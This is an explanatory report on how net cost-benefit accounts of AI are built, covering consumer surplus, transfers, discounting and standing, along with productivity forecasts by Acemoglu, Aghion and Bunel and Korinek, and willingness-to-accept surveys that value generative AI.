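# Adding up the harms and benefits of AI: how net cost-benefit accounts are made and where they go wrong

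## What a net account of AI must include

Cost-benefit analysis judges a project or policy by valuing its good and bad effects in money and subtracting the bad from the good. Governments have used it for decades to choose between roads, flood defences and safety rules. Economists and others now apply parts of it to artificial intelligence (AI). Some estimate what AI adds to output, or what chatbots are worth to their users; others count the electricity, the fraud and the lost jobs. Far fewer subtract the harms from the benefits to get a net figure.

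What they would get, if they did it properly, is AI's net social benefit: all gains minus all losses to everyone counted, compared with what would have happened otherwise. For one use of AI over one year, the sum is

Net benefit = change in consumer surplus + change in producers' profit + change in public revenue − change in external damage

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a translation service and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $10. If the service becomes free, the surplus is $30. Producers' profit is revenue minus costs, for every producer whose position changes, and that includes the rival who loses customers. Workers belong under this heading too, as sellers of labour: what they stand to lose is the gap between their wage and the value of the next best use of their time. Public revenue means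 taxes received minus subsidies paid. External damage covers externalities, the costs that fall on people who are not party to the transaction, such as the neighbours of a power station that burns more gas because of a new data centre. (External benefits go in the same place with the opposite sign.)

Published models tend to include the parts of this sum that are relevant to their question. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents shop between two simulated sellers, adds the buyer's surplus to the sellers' profits and subtracts the cost of the agent's computing, even when the agent buys nothing. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that risks a security breach by deploying AI, and subtracts the damage to outsiders from the firm's profit. In that model, a firm left to itself never deploys less AI than would be best for society, and often deploys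 more, because outsiders bear part of the damage from a breach.

Total welfare can fall even when AI lowers prices. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market where a flood of cheap AI content reduces prices but is a nuisance to everyone who buys there. Total welfare falls only if buyers' sensitivity to the nuisance exceeds a certain threshold. The model shows that this outcome is possible, but estimating how likely it is would require measuring that sensitivity.

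Each harm or benefit in a net account is a change, so the account needs a counterfactual baseline to measure it from. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, calls this baseline "business as usual", meaning the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue. That outcome is hard to forecast for AI. Without a particular chatbot, people would still have search engines and colleagues, and most would probably have a competitor's chatbot.

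### Why GDP is a poor substitute

Many estimates of the gains from AI are given as additions to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. The warning against treating GDP as a measure of welfare is about as old as the statistic. Simon Kuznets told the US Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (International Panel on Social Progress [IPSP], 2026).

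Part of the trouble is that GDP counts spending that at best puts people back where they were, such as when a household pays someone to remove a computer virus or a government hires more people to fight online crime. GDP also rises for reasons that hardly affect anyone's life. Ireland's 26% growth figure, for example, owed much to multinational companies moving intellectual property onto Irish books. Van de Ven and Zwijnenburg (2024) reproduce the headlines about that figure in a presentation on the revision of the international rules for national accounts.

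A net account must also include what GDP leaves out. GDP directly captures almost none of the value that people get from free services, which have no price, or from unpaid work at home. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of the revised rules, stresses that shifts between paid and unpaid work matter for understanding economic trends. If someone stops paying a tax adviser and fills in the form with a free chatbot, the adviser's fee drops out of GDP, though the person may well be better off.

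Statisticians know that GDP does not fully capture the value of free products. One of the guidance notes that Van de Ven and Zwijnenburg list covers how to value them in a satellite account, a set of figures that sits beside GDP without changing it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes another approach, GDP-B, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to try to measure the value of new and zero-price goods. The same paper argues that harms, consumer surplus, income and output are not interchangeable. An IMF comparison of AI's extra growth with its extra carbon does not fully follow this rule, because it sets output against a harm.

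Output and welfare can even move in opposite directions. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, points out that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a hostile blog post, reports his estimate that revenue from such tasks might raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. He derives the estimate from the harms of social media, and the post objects that he gives no reason to expect AI's harms to be similar. This is a serious objection to the size of the figure, but it doesn't change the accounting point that people can pay for something, and so add it to GDP, even though it makes them worse off.

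HM Treasury tells officials to leave changes in GDP out of the comparison between options. It also bars them from counting multiplier effects, the further rounds of spending that follow when a project pays wages, because almost any public spending produces these effects, whether or not it is worthwhile. Promoters of a data centre who count the meals its builders buy could claim the same benefit for a useless construction project.

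### Transfers and double counting

A transfer moves money from one group to another without using up or creating resources. A resource cost uses up labour, energy or equipment that could have made something else. If a seller raises a price by $5 and the buyer buys anyway, the buyer is $5 worse off, the seller is $5 better off, and total surplus does not change. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* derives this result for its simulated market, and adds that the total can change once buyers or sellers respond by changing their behaviour.

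Real cases often mix resource costs and transfers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists rising electricity prices among AI's externalities. It reports that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Part of such an increase may pay for new lines and power plants, which is a resource cost. Another part may pay existing generators more for the same electricity, which is a transfer from households to the generators' owners. An account that enters the whole $27 as a loss to households must also enter the owners' extra profit as a gain.

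One reasonable objection to letting transfers cancel is that it hides real losses, as Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research group, argued in a letter on US guidance. The letter cites a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance, in which billions of dollars of lost benefits appeared only as a "transfer" from poor households to the government. It favours weighting gains and losses by income, so that a dollar counts for more in a poorer household. HM Treasury partly addresses the objection. It lets officials leave transfers out of the main sum but requires them to show who gains and who loses.

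Double counting is entering the same gain or loss twice under different names. Suppose an AI tool saves an employee an hour and the employer sells what the employee makes in that hour. Adding the value of the hour to the employer's extra profit counts the hour twice. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* shows how to avoid this on the cost side. Let *p* be the chance of a breach, *L* the firm's own loss, and *e* the damage to outsiders as a fraction of *L*. Total expected damage is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, but the firm's profit already reflects its own expected loss, *p* × *L*, so the model subtracts only *e* × *p* × *L*. With a 10% chance of a $10 million loss and *e* at one half, total expected damage is $1.5 million, but the right deduction is $0.5 million because profit already reflects the firm's $1 million share.

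### A free chatbot, worked through

This invented example covers one year. A company offers a free chatbot to a million people. Each saves ten hours compared with the search engine they would otherwise have used, and an hour is worth $10 to them, so users gain $100 million. The company earns nothing and spends $60 million, including an electricity bill that contains $2 million of tax. The power station's exhaust does $3 million of harm to people nearby. A fraudster uses the chatbot to write convincing letters and steals $20 million that he would not otherwise have got. His victims and their banks spend time and equipment worth $6 million dealing with the thefts. For simplicity, the search company's profits do not change and the fraudster's time is worth nothing.

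The stolen money is a loss to the victims and a gain to the thief, so it appears twice in the account, with opposite signs. The net benefit is 100 − 60 + 2 − 3 − 6 = $33 million. Each of the last three columns of the table contains one mistake.

| $ million | Correct | Maker's loss left out | Theft as a resource loss | Baseline of no technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' surplus | +100 | +100 | +100 | +600 |
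| Maker's profit | −60 | – | −60 | −60 |
| Public revenue | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Pollution | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Handling the fraud | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Stolen money | −20 + 20 | −20 + 20 | −20 | −20 + 20 |
| **Net benefit** | **+33** | **+93** | **+13** | **+533** |

Leaving out the maker's loss nearly triples the answer. This mistake is easy to make with AI, because a free product can seem to be all benefit when people don't see the investors who pay for it. The $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus from generative AI, for example, covers only the first row.

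The fraud moved $20 million from its victims to the thieves but did not destroy it, so the resource cost is only the $6 million of time and equipment. Counting the stolen money as a loss to society wrongly lowers the figure to $13 million.

The third and largest mistake is to measure from the wrong baseline. Suppose the same tasks would have taken each user sixty extra hours without computers or search engines. Against that baseline, the chatbot appears to deliver $600 million, but people already had most of that benefit from older tools. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a competitor would have served the same people equally well, most of the $100 million disappears, and so does much of the added cost, since the competitor's servers would have done the work.

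The tax and the pollution associated with the electricity are separate entries, though they can look like one. The maker's $2 million of tax is part of its $60 million of spending and comes back as public revenue, so it cancels out. The $3 million of pollution still counts, whether or not anyone taxes it. Listing the electricity bill separately would count it twice, because the maker's loss already includes it.

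### Averages, one-off costs and discounting

The correct figure is $33 per user. A second million users would not necessarily bring another $33 million, because early users are often those with the most to gain. Suppose the newcomers save only two hours each, worth $20 million in all, and serving them costs the maker $30 million more. The expansion loses $10 million, before counting any extra pollution or fraud. The whole service still shows a gain of $23 million, or $11.50 for each of its two million users. Anyone deciding whether to expand needs to know the marginal effect, the effect of doing a little more, which is negative here even though the average effect is positive.

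A net account must also separate costs that come once, such as training a model or putting up a building, from those that recur every year. Setting the full price of a data centre against a single year of benefits understates the net benefit of AI, while leaving out the price of the building overstates it. Suppose that $25 million of the chatbot maker's $60 million went on training, and that the service then runs for two more years with nothing else changed. Each later year yields 33 + 25 = $58 million. Someone deciding at the end of the first year whether to keep the chatbot going should look only at the $58 million, because the training money has been spent whatever they decide. HM Treasury calls such spending a sunk cost and excludes it from appraisal. Someone deciding whether to train the next model must still count the cost of training it.

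Adding up net benefits over several years requires discounting, which gives less weight to gains and losses the later they come. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) gives the standard formula. The present value of a net benefit that arrives in *t* years is that benefit divided by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 3%, the chatbot's net benefits over three years are worth 33 + 58/1.03 + 58/1.03², or about $144 million.

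The discount rate rests partly on evidence and partly on ethics. Britain's long-standing rate of 3.5% combined 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people expect to be richer later and so get less out of an extra pound, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. In November 2026 the government cut the rate to 3% after Freeman and Groom's review (University of York, 2026). In the United States, OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from the White House office that reviews regulations, applies 7%, so a $200 million cost that begins three years after the base year counts as $163 million. The choice of rate makes little difference over a few years, but $1 billion of damage thirty years away has a present value of about $412 million at 3% and about $131 million at 7%.

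The discount rate depends on how fast people expect consumption to grow, and some forecasters expect AI to change that growth. In the version of the formula that Freeman and Groom recommend, growth of 1.5% a year gives a rate of 1.875% before any allowance for project risk, while growth of 5% gives 6.25%. A technology big enough to alter the growth of the whole economy therefore also alters the rate at which its own future effects are discounted. For projects that are not small relative to the economy, Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a centrally set rate and recommend an explicit analysis of welfare.

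### Whose gains and losses count

A person has standing in a cost-benefit analysis if the analysis counts their gains and losses. HM Treasury normally gives standing only to residents of the United Kingdom. As *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) recounts, the US guidance of 2023 allowed analysts to count gains and losses to people abroad in some cases. The government withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

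For AI this choice can determine the result, because the users, the developers and the data centres are often in different countries. Suppose that the chatbot's users, the fraud victims and the banks are all British, while the maker, the power station and its neighbours, and the thief are abroad. The net benefit to Britain is 100 − 20 − 6 = $74 million. The stolen money no longer cancels out, because it has left the country. For the rest of the world, the sum is −60 + 2 − 3 + 20, a loss of $41 million. Together the two figures give the original total of $33 million. A newspaper could report either one as "the net benefit of the chatbot" without making an arithmetical error.

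Academic models involve the same kind of choice, sometimes stated in a single line. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of how a region's service firms adopt AI, counts gains and losses to the region's workers and to the owners of its firms, wherever those owners live. Wages cancel out because they are transfers between these two groups. The model leaves out the company that supplies the AI, so payments to that company count as a loss. This is sensible for a regional government deciding what to encourage, but it would be a strange basis for a claim about AI's effect on humanity.

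An analyst might also deny the thief standing, on the ground that a society need not count the proceeds of crime as a benefit. The chatbot's net figure then falls to $13 million, the same as in the column that mistakenly treats theft as a loss of resources rather than a transfer, but here the lower figure rests on a moral judgement that the analyst can state. Income weights also lower the net figure. Suppose the victims have half the average income and the thief has exactly the average. With the weighting strength that Freeman and Groom recommend, a dollar taken from the victims counts about 2.4 times as much as a dollar gained by the thief. The $20 million theft then produces a weighted loss of about $28 million, which would cancel most of the chatbot's gain if every other line is left unweighted.

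### Why "AI" is an awkward unit

The chatbot was one product with one baseline, whereas "AI" covers software that reads mammograms, writes advertisements, steers drones and drafts fraudulent letters, and the term's boundaries are vague. Faivre and Cen find that "AI-ness" is difficult to define even for tax purposes. They ask whether the electricity behind ordinary search results counts as AI-related, given that those results indirectly generate data for training AI models. Anyone calculating a total for all of AI has to answer hundreds of questions like this one, and two careful people could answer them differently and reach very different totals.

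Even an agreed total would compare the world as it is with a world without AI, which nobody can choose. A hospital decides whether to buy a particular scanner program, a council decides whether to permit a data centre, and a company decides whether to release a model this month or test it for longer. Even a sweeping measure, such as a tax on all AI computing, requires a marginal estimate of what would change if the tax were introduced.

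The invented chatbot shows the limits of a total. An identity check that stopped all of the fraud without troubling honest users, at $4 million a year, would be worth installing. It would save the $6 million that victims and banks now spend, raising the net benefit from $33 million to $35 million. But the chatbot does more good than harm with or without the check, so knowing only that would not tell the company whether to install one.

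## Economic models of AI's effect on productivity

Most estimates of AI's effect on a whole economy are of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. When TFP rises, a country produces more with the same workers and machines. TFP is therefore a better guide to benefit than GDP, which also rises when people work longer hours or build more offices. But TFP covers only part of a net account, because it measures production and leaves out harm to third parties.

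### From single tasks to the whole economy

Many of these models use a method from Acemoglu. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as checking an invoice or answering a complaint, and asks how much cheaper AI makes each one. He then uses Hulten's theorem (1978) to calculate the effect on the whole economy. Under the theorem, the gain in TFP is the sum of the savings on all the tasks, each weighted by the task's share of GDP. If a task makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. The calculation doesn't require tracing the effects through suppliers and customers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that the result is only approximate for large changes and assumes an efficient economy.

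Acemoglu needs four numbers to apply the theorem:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

Exposed tasks are those that AI could do or substantially help with. Acemoglu's values give a productivity gain of 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66% over ten years. The product of the first two numbers is the share of the economy that AI affects (4.6%), and the product of the last two is the cost saving on the affected tasks (about 14%). The calculation includes labour's share because AI reduces only the wage cost of a task in this model.

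The 0.66% is a change in the level of productivity. After the ten years, the economy stays 0.66% more productive than it would have been, but these savings add nothing further to growth.

Acemoglu took the first three numbers from other people's studies. The exposure figure is based on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task in American occupations a language model could handle. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. According to Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024), the 27% is the average of two trials, one in which customer-service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive and one in which professionals gained 40% on writing tasks. Acemoglu left out a third trial, in which programmers gained 56%, because he considered its task too narrow.

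### Where a tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, this would mean roughly $2 trillion of extra output a year instead of $200 billion. The inputs in the table below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison updated in November 2026. The last column is this report's own calculation from those inputs.

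| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10.3** | **100%** |

Each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of that input's ratio divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio. Logarithms are used because the inputs multiply each other, so an input's contribution in percentage points depends on the values of the others. Tripling exposure, for example, adds 1.3 points with Acemoglu's values for the other inputs and 4.6 points with Aghion and Bunel's. Its share in logarithms is the same whichever input changes first.

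The difference in labour share is hardly a disagreement. Aghion and Bunel had no better figure, so they kept the 57% that Acemoglu was using at the time. With that share, Acemoglu's April 2024 draft gave a gain of 0.71%. He later used a lower share, which reduced the gain to 0.66%.

Four-fifths of the gap between the two estimates comes from the two inputs that determine how much of the economy AI will reach. Only a sixth comes from the saving per task, which is what productivity trials measure, so more and better trials would be useful but could not by themselves bring the estimates close together.

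### How much work is exposed

Part of the exposure gap comes from how economists read the same scale. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, starts from the same ratings as Acemoglu but puts exposure at 40% instead of 20%. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do: none, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99% and all of it. They also scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, took 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, and excluded the middle group because he counted only tasks above half.

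Arnon includes the middle group at 70% and gives the next group 95%, compared with Acemoglu's 75%. Arnon's choice is closer to the original definitions. With 40% exposure and Acemoglu's other three inputs, the ten-year productivity gain doubles to 1.3%.

Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a different kind of study, which compares AI with the abilities a job requires instead of rating tasks one by one. The study gives a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. That assumption looks fairly safe, since Arnon finds that 42% of jobs and 40% of labour income are exposed. The 60% itself is harder to defend, because both task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite give less than 20%.

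### How much of it is worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that if American businesses each deployed their own systems, automation would save money on tasks that account for 23% of the wages spent on visual work. The researchers identified 420 visual tasks and asked people familiar with the jobs how accurate a system would need to be. They then compared the cost of building and running such a system for five years with the wages it would replace. In one of their examples, a bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost.

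Aghion and Bunel object that the 23% reflects costs at one moment, while the forecast covers a decade. They use a chart by Svanberg and colleagues that shows how the share rises as systems get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, which is one estimate for computing, the share reaches about 50% in ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. The objection is sound, but the projected 50% share is less certain, because computing is only part of a system's cost, and engineering and data may not get cheaper as fast.

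More fundamentally, a figure for vision systems may not apply to chatbots. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the two technologies are similar enough to have similar economic effects. AI could technically do 80% of vision tasks, but only 23% are worth automating, and the paper attributes much of this gap to the cost of adapting a system to each business. Language models need adapting too, but a firm can start with a subscription to a model that millions of others also use.

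*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by some of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Partial automation is often cheapest because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. When each firm pays for its own vision system, automation is worthwhile for only about 11% of the relevant pay, but that figure rises sharply when all firms that do the same task share one system. Much office use of language models resembles the shared case, so a profitable share of 23% is probably too low for it. With Arnon's 40% exposure, a 50% profitable share and Acemoglu's other two inputs, the formula gives a ten-year gain of 2.9%.

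### How much each task saves

Acemoglu's 27% comes from trials of tools that are now long out of date. One of them, the writing experiment, used ChatGPT-3.5. In the newer trials that Fruits and Stout review in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), time savings are still mostly between 15% and 50%, though some gains are larger. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI lowers the cost of a task by 26% to 36% where people use it. On that evidence, Acemoglu's figure is a little low.

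The way people use AI has changed since the early trials, in which a person did the work with suggestions from AI. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through its chat service now looks like delegation, where the user hands over a task and the model carries it out. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, the share is about three-quarters. Trials of assistants provide little evidence about the savings on work that people hand over entirely. Those savings could be much larger where results are easy to check.

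A single percentage saving also leaves out improvement after a task is automated. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that if automation proceeds gradually, a firm replaces labour with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They put the historical difference at three percentage points a year or more. With wages and machine rents unchanged, three points a year makes a task about 26% cheaper after ten years, close to the saving that Acemoglu assumes.

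### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their paper through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Claude's developer, though they write that the views are their own. They call their scenarios illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass of tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
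| Fall in cost per use (in logarithms) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **TFP gain over six years** | **0.7%** | **3.1%** | **13.4%** |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Multiplying the four inputs gives nearly the published TFP gains (0.72%, 3.24% and 14.4%), which differ slightly because the paper solves its full model exactly. Although the formula looks like Acemoglu's, its inputs differ in meaning. The affected mass is a share of the economy's wage bill, whereas Acemoglu uses a share of GDP. The diffusion share is how often people will use AI on the affected tasks in 2030, whereas Acemoglu's 23% is how much automation would be profitable. A firm that could profit from AI but has not yet adopted it counts towards the 23% but not towards the diffusion share.

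The savings are also measured on different scales. A fall of 0.30 in the logarithm of a task's cost makes the task 26% cheaper, which is close to Acemoglu's 27%. The same change makes a worker 35% more productive, but using 35% as the cost saving in Acemoglu's formula would overstate the gain. The periods also differ, at six years and ten. Splitting the gap as above would therefore be misleading here, and annual rates are safer to compare. The MIT Stone Center puts the scenarios at 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year, against 0.07 for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel.

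All the scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI doing 1.4% of all work. This is the share of tasks that AI affects (14%, judging by how people use Claude) multiplied by the share of the work it does on those tasks (about 10%, based loosely on surveys of firms). By 2030, AI does 4% of all work in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore requires a twentyfold rise in three and a half years, while the saving on each use also grows. The paper does not rule this out, but it offers no evidence that use will spread that fast.

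GDP rises much more than TFP in every scenario, because AI makes it worthwhile to build more data centres and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. People have to consume less or borrow from abroad to pay for the extra capital, so the 32% increase in GDP overstates the net benefit.

### Slow adoption and adjustment costs

Replacing old inputs with newer ones mostly raises the estimates. The main reasons to lower them are timing and the difficulty of the remaining work. Acemoglu argues that his own figure may be too high because the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear outcome for an AI system to learn from.

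Firms also need time to reorganise. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine attached to one central shaft. Large gains came only from the 1910s, thirty years after the invention, when small motors let managers place machines wherever the work required. Aghion and Bunel count from the machine learning of the 1990s, so they expect AI's effect within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the effect in the 2050s.

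They also make a separate estimate from history. If AI boosts labour productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, growth rises by 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches computers and the internet in the United States around 2000, growth rises by 0.8 points. This method uses none of the formula's four inputs, but it assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which is much of what is in dispute.

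Firms also have to spend money on reorganising before they benefit from it. Fruits and Stout describe a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity stalls or falls while firms redesign their work and retrain staff, then rises once the investment pays off. Acemoglu's formula includes the eventual saving but has no term for this investment. A net account would count it as a one-off cost, like the cost of training a model. The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, since they could mean either that an AI boom is delayed or that it will never come.

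Arnon builds delay into his forecast by multiplying the long-run gain by an adoption rate based on the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Between 40% and 50% of workers typically use such a technology at work ten years after it reaches the mass market. He forecasts that AI will make both TFP and GDP 1.5% higher in 2035 than they would otherwise have been. The gain reaches almost 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

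### The wider spread of forecasts

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates the gains for 65 American industries separately and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Its model allows for the Baumol effect, in which the industries that improve fastest shrink as a share of spending because their products get cheaper, so slower industries count for more in overall growth. Arnon, by contrast, expects the industries most exposed to AI to grow as a share of the economy. Because their productivity was already rising faster, he estimates that this shift keeps growth about 0.04 percentage points higher even after adoption is complete.

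Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, estimates that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*. His method includes investment in data and other intangible assets. His figures are not directly comparable with the TFP estimates, because labour productivity is output per hour of work and can rise just because workers get more equipment. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published predictions, lists additions to yearly growth ranging from 0.07%, Acemoglu's estimate, to 18% in a scenario with artificial general intelligence and a collapse in wages.

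A large survey suggests that different views of how capable AI will become explain little of these differences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts predicted 3.5% growth by 2050 when asked to assume extremely rapid progress. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. Most of the rest must come from disagreement about how an economy responds to a given level of AI.

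### What the models leave out

Hulten's theorem leaves out external harm because it assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect the full cost of what people buy. Suppose AI halves the labour cost of a company that sells worthless supplements through misleading advertisements. The formula counts the saving as a productivity gain, in proportion to the company's share of GDP, and leaves out the harm to customers. Acemoglu calculates the effect of harmful new tasks separately from his 0.66% figure. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits catastrophic risks and disruption in financial markets.

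TFP also doesn't measure who gains. In the extreme scenario for 2030, income from capital is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while total income from labour is only 0.5% higher. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers, the paper's term for people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, are unemployed. The GDP figure already reflects the output that these people no longer produce, so subtracting their lost wages from it would count part of the loss twice. Losing a career also causes distress, which the model doesn't include.

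Scientific discovery could matter more than any saving on existing tasks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, with inventions with longer-lasting effects, such as the microscope. Aghion and Bunel leave discovery out of their estimate but suggest it could raise growth permanently.

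Korinek and colleagues do include discovery, but even their extreme scenario adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. The number is small in large part because of the model's design. Research spending takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, however good AI is at research, so an economy that is a third larger does about a third more research. That research then has only a few years to produce results. New ideas in the model also do not improve AI, so there is no cycle of AI research producing better AI. Korinek and colleagues accept that their figure is probably a lower bound.

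The formula also leaves out new products, because it values AI by the costs it removes from existing tasks, and a medicine that nobody could make before has no earlier cost to reduce. Arnon says his forecast omits new products and changes in quality, which may get better or worse. The models also ignore most of what people do with AI outside work. Korinek and colleagues, for example, put no value on its use at home.

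## Surveys that ask what people would accept to give up AI

Home use of AI, which productivity models mostly omit, appears to save people time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked American households' browsing at home between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT substantially increased leisure browsing but did not change the time people spent on productive online tasks. Stanford University (2026) reports from the same research that AI made people 76% to 176% more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and shopping. Browsing records don't include the dollar value of such gains, which a net account needs.

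Researchers can estimate the dollar value of AI to its users by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to go without it. Economists call this amount willingness to accept (WTA). Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) applied the method to free online services and found that the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to leave the site for a month. The $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus from generative AI comes from the same kind of survey.

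### One question and seven prices

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American users of generative AI through Prolific, an online research platform, for their paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked whether each person would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After cleaning the data, they had 1,908 answers, or about 270 for each sum.

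A single yes or no doesn't reveal anyone's exact price. But the share of people who refuse falls as the offer rises, and a curve through those shares describes the whole population of users. The researchers fitted a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices, to the logarithm of the offer. It can be written as

Share who refuse = 1 / (1 + (offer / median)^slope)

The median was about $11.40 a month, so half of users would go without AI for a month for less than that, and the other half would refuse that amount. The slope determines how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises.

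The average WTA is the area under the curve. Someone who would accept no less than $80 refuses every offer from $1 to $79, so adding up the share of people who refuse at each dollar amount gives the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added up the shares from zero to their highest offer, $500, and got $124.50 a month. They multiplied this by 115 million users and 12 months to reach $172 billion a year. The 115 million users are 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out older users and is too low in that respect.

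The amount people would accept to give up AI (WTA) already accounts for what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it and will factor in that saving, so their answer should equal their consumer surplus. This reasoning fails when an employer pays for the subscription, because the user saves nothing by giving it up. The survey counts these users among its paying subscribers, who make up a quarter of the sample.

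### How much depends on the cap

The average is about eleven times the median, so a minority of users with very high valuations must account for most of the total. The survey gives little information about how high those valuations go. When someone refuses $500, it records only the refusal, and the calculation counts that person's valuation as exactly $500.

The paper doesn't report the slope of its curve, but the published median and average imply a slope of about 0.41. With any slope below 1, refusals fall so slowly at high prices that the area under the curve grows without limit, making the average infinite unless it is capped. An infinite value is unrealistic, but the result means that the total depends on the cap chosen, as the table shows. Apart from the published $500 row, the table's figures were calculated for this report from the median of $11.48 in the paper's results table, a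 slope of 0.41 and 115.33 million users.

| Highest value counted | Average per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $400 | $106 | $147 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

Nearly half of the published total comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the survey offered those two amounts but nothing in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500, and some of them would presumably have refused higher offers too.

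However, the curve predicts more refusals at $500 than the survey found. It predicts that 17.5% of people would refuse, or about 48 of the roughly 270 who saw the offer, but only 12%, or about 33 people, did. The gap matters because people who refuse $500 account for about $88 of the $124.50 average on the fitted curve. A curve with the same median that passes through 12% at $500 gives an average of about $100 and a total of about $138 billion (also calculated here). That curve might fit the other six offers less well, so it can check the published figure but not replace it. Still, it shows that the estimate could be a fifth too high even if everyone answered sincerely.

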